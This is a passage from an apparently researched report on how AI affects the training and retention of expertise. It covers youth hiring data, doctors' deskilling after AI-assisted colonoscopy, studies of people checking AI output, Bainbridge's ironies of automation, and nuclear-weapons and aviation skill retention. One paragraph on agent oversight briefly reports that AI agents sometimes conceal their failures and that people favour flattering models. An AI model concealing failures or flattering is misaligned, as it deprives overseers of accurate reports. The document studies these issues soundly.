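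Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed in response to an earlier estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. One rival explanation for the fall in young workers' employment is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The result is almost unchanged after adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, with young employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still falling about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. But the measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and reflects manufacturing and construction better than office work.

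Education makes more difference. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range, because education could be a separate cause of the gap or the means by which AI produces it.

By mid-2020, young people in the jobs most exposed to AI had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed a pandemic boom. The remaining 17 came after late 2022, when the boom's gains were already gone, so they are harder to attribute to the end of the boom.

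Census data raise a further doubt, because between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. The evidence for a real change is therefore strongest for the kind of office work that Garicano and Rayo's theory of apprenticeship describes, and weak for the economy as a whole.

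### France, Canada and the reasons for disagreement

Hiring in France follows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks, such as translation, journalism and financial analysis. The French figures shown here beside the American ones come from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

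| Country and age group | What researchers counted | Change in exposed jobs | Change in less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | People employed | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The French fall in hiring cannot be compared directly with the smaller American fall in employment, because departures fell in France too. Suppose that 1,000 young people a year used to start permanent jobs in an exposed occupation and 1,000 used to leave. After the French changes, 720 start and 770 leave, so the occupation loses 50 young people a year, rather than the 280 it would lose if only hiring had fallen. This may partly explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Occupations like this one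 have fewer trainees, but each stays longer and has more time to learn.

Canadian researchers were more sceptical. A Statistics Canada study of November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, the news site Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). In January, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) had found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

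Weak youth hiring in Canada has causes other than AI. *The Weakest Link* finds that young Canadians are concentrated in work such as stacking shelves, serving customers and operating tills, where vacancies have fallen faster than elsewhere. A slump in those jobs lowers youth hiring even without AI. It also narrows any gap between jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs, because it reduces hiring in the unexposed ones. The slump could equally hide a small effect of AI or rule out a large one.

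The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while people who held such jobs were no more likely than other workers to lose or leave theirs. That agrees with the American and French pattern, though the comparison starts in 2019 and so includes changes from before ChatGPT. OECD (2026) also reports that young people's position in its member countries was deteriorating before large language models arrived, and its evidence does not show that AI is responsible.

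The researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, like Bergeaud and colleagues, find in their data that young people do worse in exposed jobs than in other jobs. Statistics Canada and the OECD ask whether AI explains why young people in general are struggling, and so far it seems to explain little of it. Both findings can be true, since most young people's first jobs are not in translation or software.

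### Whether experience still pays

Experienced workers' steadier employment could mean that AI has not replaced what they know, or that they already had jobs when firms stopped hiring.

The ages in the American study make the second explanation more plausible. Anyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was 22 or younger in November 2022, so most had yet to find their first full-time job, while most people in their forties already had one. If a firm cut hiring equally at every age, its number of employees aged 22 to 25 would fall first, because they turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than this would explain, and did not do so for other groups.

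Pay offers a better test. Starting pay for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed jobs than in others, which suggests that new employers value their experience. If employers kept veterans only because dismissing them is expensive, they would have no reason to compete for veterans from elsewhere. Among people who stayed at the same firm, however, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, perhaps because these employees have fewer attractive offers elsewhere and the firm need not pay much to keep them. Both differences are small, and base pay leaves out the bonuses and shares that make up much of what senior people earn.

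Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), as summarised by AI World, examined 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They classed firms as AI adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate AI. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at adopters while senior employment continued to grow. The cost of dismissal can explain why firms kept their senior staff, but not why their numbers grew, unless the firms were promoting juniors they had already hired.

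Employment of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this held after adjusting for education. Experience probably still protects workers in these occupations, though some of that apparent protection comes from already having the job. The protection may depend on schooling too. In occupations with few graduates, workers up to age 30 also fared worse where exposure to AI was high.

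A veteran's salary is poor evidence that their knowledge is right, because employers pay for what clients will buy, and clients may keep buying an outdated method for years. The salary also doesn't show that the next generation should learn the same things, because a firm may value its seniors for directing AI and no longer need the skills they learned as juniors.

### Hiring is easier to count than mentoring

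Payroll records do not show whether senior staff read juniors' drafts, explain mistakes or hand over difficult clients. Mentoring could get worse while hiring held steady, as in Ide's 2026 model, or improve while hiring fell, if the same seniors had fewer juniors to teach.

One of the few datasets that records teaching comes from software, where engineers comment in writing on one another's code. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, compares engineers at a large firm who sat near all their teammates with engineers whose teams were split between buildings. Those who sat together received more comments on their code, and the difference narrowed when the offices closed in the pandemic. Senior engineers who sat with their juniors also wrote less code. The study is about distance, not AI, but the same comparison before and after a team adopts an AI assistant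 would show whether seniors comment less and whether juniors stop asking questions.

Matthew Beane, who studies work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that mentoring was failing among trainees who already had training places. *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on two years of observation at five hospital sites, where he compared conventional and robotic surgery, and on interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

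In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands. A trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way, moves on to closing wounds, and takes over more of the operation as the surgeon comes to trust them. With a robot, one surgeon at a console controls all the instruments and can do nearly the whole operation alone. Letting a trainee take the controls slows the operation and adds risk, so trainees have mostly watched.

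Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic technique early and did less general training. They spent long hours with simulators and recordings of operations, and sought out cases where they could operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. In the cultural models' terms, they used individual learning to make up for missing oblique transmission.

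This is close to a pure case of expertise being lost. The skill was still needed, the experts were in the room, and the trainees held the right jobs, so a count of trainees would not have revealed the problem. The robots made no decisions, but they weakened training by making the trainee's help unnecessary, which AI can also do. Beane studied elite hospitals while robotic surgery was still spreading. A hospital can restore some practice by buying a second console or setting aside parts of each operation for trainees.

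### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

Experts can also lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, whether doctors used AI depended on the date of the examination. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

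| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors began using AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in fewer patients when they worked without it. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less attentive without them.

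Some details suggest that lost skill doesn't explain the whole drop. The examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three, so the doctors may have been more hurried or seen different patients. They also found fewer adenomas with AI than they had earlier without it, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. The doctors also kept practising, doing almost half of the later examinations without AI. If a few months of mixed work really lowered their detection rate by a fifth, they probably lost a habit of close attention, which might return faster than a forgotten technique.

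A stronger test would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, keep the workload steady, and measure unaided detection at every centre for at least a year. It could also include trainees. The Polish doctors had learned to search the bowel before the AI arrived, but a trainee who has always had its prompts may never develop the habit. That would matter to any hospital that relies on its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

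## Studies of the people who check AI

People need more than close attention to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024. An overseer must have the power to step in, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and want to do the job properly. An employer can grant the power in a day, but the knowledge takes much longer to build up, and people get a good deal of it from older colleagues.

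### What an overseer needs to know

An overseer needs to know the subject, how AI systems fail, and the situation at hand. People can be strong in one of these and weak in another. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), practising scientists and model developers looked for errors in a language model's answers about scientific literature. In an answer about testing a microphone array, a scientist in the field noticed a mistake in the order of events that a developer missed.

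People without a developer's background can learn how a model tends to fail. In a user study in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), teaching people the patterns in a model's mistakes helped them predict when it would go wrong. Earlier research on the same task had found no improvement in the combined accuracy of people and model. One possible reason is that predicting a failure doesn't help people who can't solve the problem themselves.

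Knowledge of the situation matters most when a person has to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how some control-room operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Catching the system's errors is harder. The hardest form is knowing when to leave the system alone, so that person and AI together do better than either would separately.

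An overseer's knowledge of the situation may be out of date within minutes, while knowledge of the subject can last a career. Knowledge of how AI fails falls somewhere in between. With the 45-year half-life for surgery, 97 per cent of what a surgeon knows still holds after two years. Suppose a supplier updates the hospital's AI every six months, and each update invalidates a third of what the surgeon has learned about its mistakes. After two years, only 20 per cent of that knowledge would still hold. The update figures are invented, but *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the same danger. The system changes while the user's understanding of it is still based on an earlier version, so the user may go on trusting it for reasons that no longer apply.

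Evaluators' tools also go out of date. Programs that detect AI-written abstracts can lose accuracy when a new model version appears, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). The programs still worked after some changes, including Meta's move to a new design for Llama 4. Newer models also tend to show less of their reasoning, so evaluators who rely on reading it will need other methods.

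Some experience with AI remains useful when models change. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that people who often write with language models are good at recognising AI-written text, even from a newly released model. They judged the text by its clarity, originality and formality as well as by typical AI vocabulary. The more general signs probably stay useful longer than a list of one model's habits, though recognising a model's style is easier than finding its errors.

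### Experts and novices at finding errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. Beginners fixed the hidden error 17 per cent of the time, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so programming skill seems to have mattered more, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

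When participants missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. They spent about six minutes on those tasks, compared with eleven on the ones where they caught it.

Doctors show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

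| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was correct, the inexperienced radiologists were nearly as accurate as the very experienced ones. The gap was large only when the advice was wrong, so it would be harder to see with a more accurate AI. If radiologists relied on the suggestions to the same extent and 30 per cent of them were wrong, the very experienced radiologists would be nearly 10 percentage points more accurate overall. If 1 per cent were wrong, the gap would be less than 3 points. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might then decide that experience no longer mattered, even though very experienced radiologists would still be right more than twice as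 often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong.

AI can hide differences between programmers too. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Among the chatbot users, students who had done better on a background quiz wrote more accurate code. The agent users submitted accurate code whatever their background, but they understood it much less well than the chatbot users understood theirs. In both groups, students with a weaker background understood their code less. The agent users' code alone therefore did not show which of them would be able to oversee the agent.

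Two medical studies from 2025 also found that beginners were easier to mislead. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and by 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow wrong advice about ear infections.

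However, experts can respond to AI advice less well than non-experts. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with, and less likely to correct a mistake when the AI gave good advice. Experts also missed many of the errors that researchers planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos for *EduPanel* (2026). They detected 29 per cent of the ratings that were 2 points out and 55 per cent of those that were 4 points out.

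All these studies compare people at one point in time. Today's experts mostly learned their subject before they had AI, so their results do not show how well today's novices will check AI after ten years of working with it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Novices usually become experts by doing the work, and automation takes that practice away. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails.

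An experienced operator adjusting a plant by hand brings the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

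Mental skills suffer in the same way. Operators can work out a response to an unfamiliar fault only if they understand the process well, and Bainbridge argued that this understanding develops only through use and feedback. People who learn the theory in a classroom but don't practice it forget much of it. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Such a plant can seem safe for decades while its operators' expertise is disappearing.

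People are poor at catching a system's failures by watching it. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

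Experts in workshops run by Faas and colleagues had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper cites experiments on attention and on operators' skill, but it raises the loss of skill between generations as a concern without measuring it. The Polish endoscopy study is one of the few attempts to measure loss of skill with AI, and it covers only the first three months of AI use.

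### Whether overseeing AI agents weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some steps in their argument rest on studies, and others are their own inferences.

The studies they cite support the view that people check AI poorly and can lose skill when they use it. These include the endoscopy study, experiments in which people accepted wrong AI advice, and early evidence of weaker connections between brain regions when people write essays with a language model. On agents, they rely heavily on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers described shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct.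 Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and interviews cannot measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment partly measures this, because all its hidden errors had passed the tests and participants missed about 60 per cent of them.

Mitchell and colleagues infer that overseeing agents erodes skill over time, but their evidence for lasting harm comes mostly from people using AI in their own work or from older kinds of automation. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle bugs getting past review. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no better or worse at finding hidden errors than people who seldom did. This counts against a loss of skill, but also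 against the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The evidence is weak on both points because the experiment had only 36 participants, and the frequent users may have started with more skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, and overseers will then read them even less critically. There is some evidence for parts of this loop, since people prefer models that flatter them and agents sometimes conceal their failures, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop.

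Employers could test whether overseers lose skill by planting errors in AI agents' work and recording the share each overseer catches. If that share fell over a year, and fell less among similar people who still did the task by hand, this would be much better evidence of skill loss than interviews.

Telling overseers what they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. This fits Bainbridge's emphasis on feedback, but many overseers never hear about the errors they let through. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between.

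### Letting machines do the checking

If people are such unreliable checkers, they might do better to hand the checking to another AI or to a formal method. In some kinds of work, the evidence for this is strong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the language model Qwen3 correctly identified 96 per cent of 335 errors in radiology reports, while three radiologists identified 67, 53 and 45 per cent. Every report contained an error, so the comparison does not show how often the model would raise false alarms. Human experts had also decided which errors were real. Even so, a hospital would have good reason to use the model for a first check of its reports.

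AI reviewers do much worse when they need knowledge that nobody has written down. For *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), researchers planted bugs in short programs. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. When a bug depended on unstated knowledge of the program's field, AI reviewers caught it between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on how obscure that knowledge was. All five reviews of a function that estimated a rate between two known values criticised something else and accepted the faulty method. Someone who knew the field could have written down the missing rule, and a machine could then have tested for it.

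*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people judging whether an AI's answers matched a document. The most relevant passages let them work faster than the full document did, at about the same quality. An AI's explanation of whether the answer was right also made them faster, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate.

Mathematics is the best case for replacing the overseer's skill, because a proof assistant can verify every step. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct, and argues that mathematicians still could not rely on it, because results build on one another. If each paper has a 99 per cent chance of being correct and a result depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are correct is only about 61 per cent. Computer-checked proofs do not accumulate errors this way.

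Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language still need expert checking. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average marks for different models correlated closely with those of human experts (0.93 and 0.96), but it still recommends human checking of individual proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, but experts found that three were not errors. The judge had compared the AI's proofs with a fuller human one and mistaken a harmless omission for a gap.

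A computer check establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not why the theorem is true, whether it matters, or whether the formal statement matches what people meant to prove. Human experts judge some of these things when they read a proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which about 30 referees reviewed AI solutions to research problems. They were impressed by a novel approach to one problem, but some other work would have led to an accusation of plagiarism if a person had submitted it. A proof assistant would not detect copying, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

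People who understand a proof can also apply its ideas elsewhere. Rajagopal could assess the ideas in the AI's extension of his work as well as its individual steps. A mathematician who knows only that the proof passed can rely on the theorem, but would have to go back to the AI for the next one. That may be enough for an engineer who needs a correct formula, but it is not enough for a profession that wants to keep people who can decide what to ask.

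### Judgement about which experiments to run

Researchers learn from supervisors and colleagues how to choose experiments and interpret the results. Much of this judgement is tacit, and until recently it seemed likely to outlast skills such as programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The person or model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill did not count. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one specialised computer chip.

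Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. A model that reached the expert's score in 20 hours of computing, when the expert had needed 40, would count as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost about $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts, so models went from far below the experts to above them in less time than many doctorates take.

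For problems with a quick and reliable score, then, experienced judgement about experiments is becoming replaced expertise.

The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. If scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a new method that makes no difference will still beat the old one by a point or more about 24 per cent of the time. An overseer who had learned to ask for a second run could catch many of these false improvements, even if the AI was the better researcher overall.

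The experts showed no clear advantage in originality. Neither their submissions nor the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component.

Real research seldom comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

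*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to study. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their answers with the firm preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The test had only 92 pairs of proposals and came out before Opus 5.5. It also measures agreement with experts, so if the field's shared taste were out of date, a model would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

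Doing research well is also a different task from overseeing an AI that does it. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to flag submissions that might have broken the rules, but confirmed every flagged case themselves. The experts designed their experiments without AI, so the results do not show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do better than Opus 5.5 alone. A laboratory would need to know that before deciding how many experts to keep.

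## Institutional cases of keeping an experienced corps

Several institutions have had to decide how many experts to keep after ordinary work stopped training them. They wanted an experienced corps, a lasting group of people with enough practised skill to evaluate a system and its work. One of the longest attempts began in 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons but kept the weapons and the laboratories that had designed them.

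### What nuclear weapons designers learned from tests

Between 1989 and 1991, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Their 1995 study became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. They made up for the programs' gaps by judging which results to trust and which small defects mattered. Factories sent Livermore 150 to 200 queries a month about nicks and scratches on the parts of each weapon system. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working beside senior designers. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not. Interviewees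 estimated that the country had between 50 and 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

Laboratory staff who opposed a ban on testing had a reason to stress skills that people could learn only through testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that such skills mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have preferred to credit their programs.

Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that during an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, people grew more confident in their calculations as the pause went on, especially younger people after their senior colleagues had left. A later underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the country's weapons.

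Written records were a poor substitute for experienced people. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the first American bomb. The Soviet team still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project took, and MacKenzie reports that the team had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. Much of that time went into creating an industry to make the materials, so the four years are not a measure of how long it takes to recover the skill alone.

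### What the laboratories did instead of testing

The United States replaced nuclear tests with stockpile stewardship, a programme that combines computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and a formal yearly assessment of every type of weapon. Miller (2025) describes the assessment in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*. The team responsible for a weapon presents its evaluation to the laboratory's director. A team from the other laboratory and an internal team of critics independently examine the same weapon, and a separate panel advises the military commander. The reviewers are also designers and have done their own calculations from the same data.

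This is an expensive way to maintain judgement. Miller puts the National Nuclear Security Administration's research and engineering budget at $3.28 billion a year. Testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. The current budget pays for much besides designers' skills, and the laboratories also did research in the testing years, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of giving up tests. Miller expects that resuming tests would cost far more than the 1985 figure.

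Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that in 2005 Linton Brooks, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said everyone still at the agency's laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus, and that most of them could retire the next day. That same year, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that about 37 per cent of workers with critical skills were at or near retirement age. It also found the contractors' efforts to recruit and keep such workers generally effective. Both assessments could be right, because a laboratory can fill its posts with capable physicists who have never designed a new weapon.

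Whether stewardship has worked depends on the skill in question. Miller, a former director of Livermore, concludes that designers understand the existing weapons better than they did when they could test them. For example, simulations of past tests had seemed to violate the conservation of energy since the 1960s, and the laboratories explained the discrepancy only after testing ended. In 1992 Miller had told Congress that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. His change of mind gives his conclusion some weight, but he helped to create the programme, and most of the evidence is classified. He recommends a new outside review of the basis for confidence, since the last comparable one dates from 1999.

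The skill of redesigning weapons has fared worse. Miller writes that the ability to make major modifications has atrophied. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that has also published the case for renewed testing, agrees that extending the life of old warheads exercises only a few design skills at a time, and adds that the laboratories rely too heavily on simulation. The loss of redesign skill is probably the firmest finding about the programme, because people who disagree about testing accept it. Miller recalls joining a design group in 1974 whose new concept failed. The group designed, built and successfully tested a replacement in about four months. Probably few designers since 1992 have found out so quickly that they were wrong.

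### Guarding against overconfidence

Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories today. Miller thinks a few demonstration tests would not cure it, because they would probably succeed and make people more confident. People learn the limits of their judgement from difficult attempts that may fail.

Fusion research supplies some examples of how institutions keep an experienced corps. In December 2022, scientists at Livermore's National Ignition Facility first achieved ignition, a self-sustaining fusion reaction in a tiny capsule of fuel. When the National Academy of Sciences called success likely in 1997, its experts privately put the odds at even, according to Miller. Livermore's current director, Kim Budil, argues in Roberts's collection *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025) that such work lets staff test their judgement and keeps them humble. The Institute for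 Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports a similar argument from senior managers, who said that stewardship builds and tests judgement as nuclear tests once did, though others have contested this. A fusion experiment can prove a designer wrong about a forty-year-old warhead only where the two depend on the same physics.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's study records a related worry about incentives. In 1993, 22 leading current and former members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", particularly weapons of their own design. The yearly reviews by a rival laboratory partly address this, since a rival has less reason to approve. The reviews work only while the country pays for two teams that can each do the whole job.

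### How Los Alamos trains new designers

In the U.S. Code, Congress gives the laboratories the objective of transferring knowledge, skills and "direct experience" from one generation of designers to the next, and of continually practicing every stage of the work.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its weapons science training in its own magazine. Between 10 and 15 staff at a time take a three-year course that occupies up to 20 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that amounts to as much as a year and a half of paid time for each trainee. Even so, one of the laboratory's physicists estimates that a designer needs five to ten years to become truly productive. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard about the same range more than thirty years earlier, so better computers have apparently not shortened the apprenticeship.

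The laboratory has also made more than 100 video recordings of experienced staff, many of them close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, told the magazine that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". An AI system called Terrier searches more than two million documents and answers questions with passages from them. The project manager estimated that one person would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue the whole archive. These records help someone who already knows what to ask, but they cannot correct a trainee's mistakes.

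Designers should learn more from the W93, the first new US warhead in nearly 30 years, because they have to make decisions that nobody has made for them. They are documenting their reasons as they go, which their predecessors seldom had time to do.

Long training also hides the effect of cutting recruitment. Suppose a laboratory needs 50 qualified designers, who each train for ten years and then work for thirty. If their ages are evenly spread and nobody leaves early, the laboratory must start training five people every three years. The table shows what happens if it recruits nobody for ten years and then returns to its old rate.

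| Years since recruitment stopped | Qualified designers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 10 (recruitment resumes) | 50 |
| 20 | 33 |
| 40 | 33 |
| 50 | 50 |

Throughout the ten-year freeze, people already in training replace those who retire, so the freeze seems only to save money. The shortage begins only when the freeze ends, and lasts for decades unless the laboratory recruits faster than before, but by then it has fewer experts to teach the larger intake. A profession that stops hiring juniors because AI does their work could face a similarly delayed shortage.

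### Flying by hand

Airline pilots kept their jobs when computers took over most of the flying, but they got much less practice flying by hand. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died.

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, urged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. This gives pilots practice without extra flights, although hand flying takes up attention that a busy crew may need for something else. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

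In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

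The experiment included only 16 pilots, too few to show how common the problem is. But the results fit Bainbridge's warning about mental skills, and suggest that pilots who steer by hand for a few minutes while the computer still shows the route may be practising the skill that least needs practice. A hospital or software firm that sets aside time to work without AI could make the same mistake. The software firm, for example, might have programmers practise typing code when they are losing the ability to work out why it fails.

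### The US Navy's return to the stars

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars with a sextant, which measures angles, and it needs no satellite signal. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), a Naval Academy announcement, reports that the US Navy's training programme for university students stopped teaching it in 2000 and that the academy removed it in 2006.

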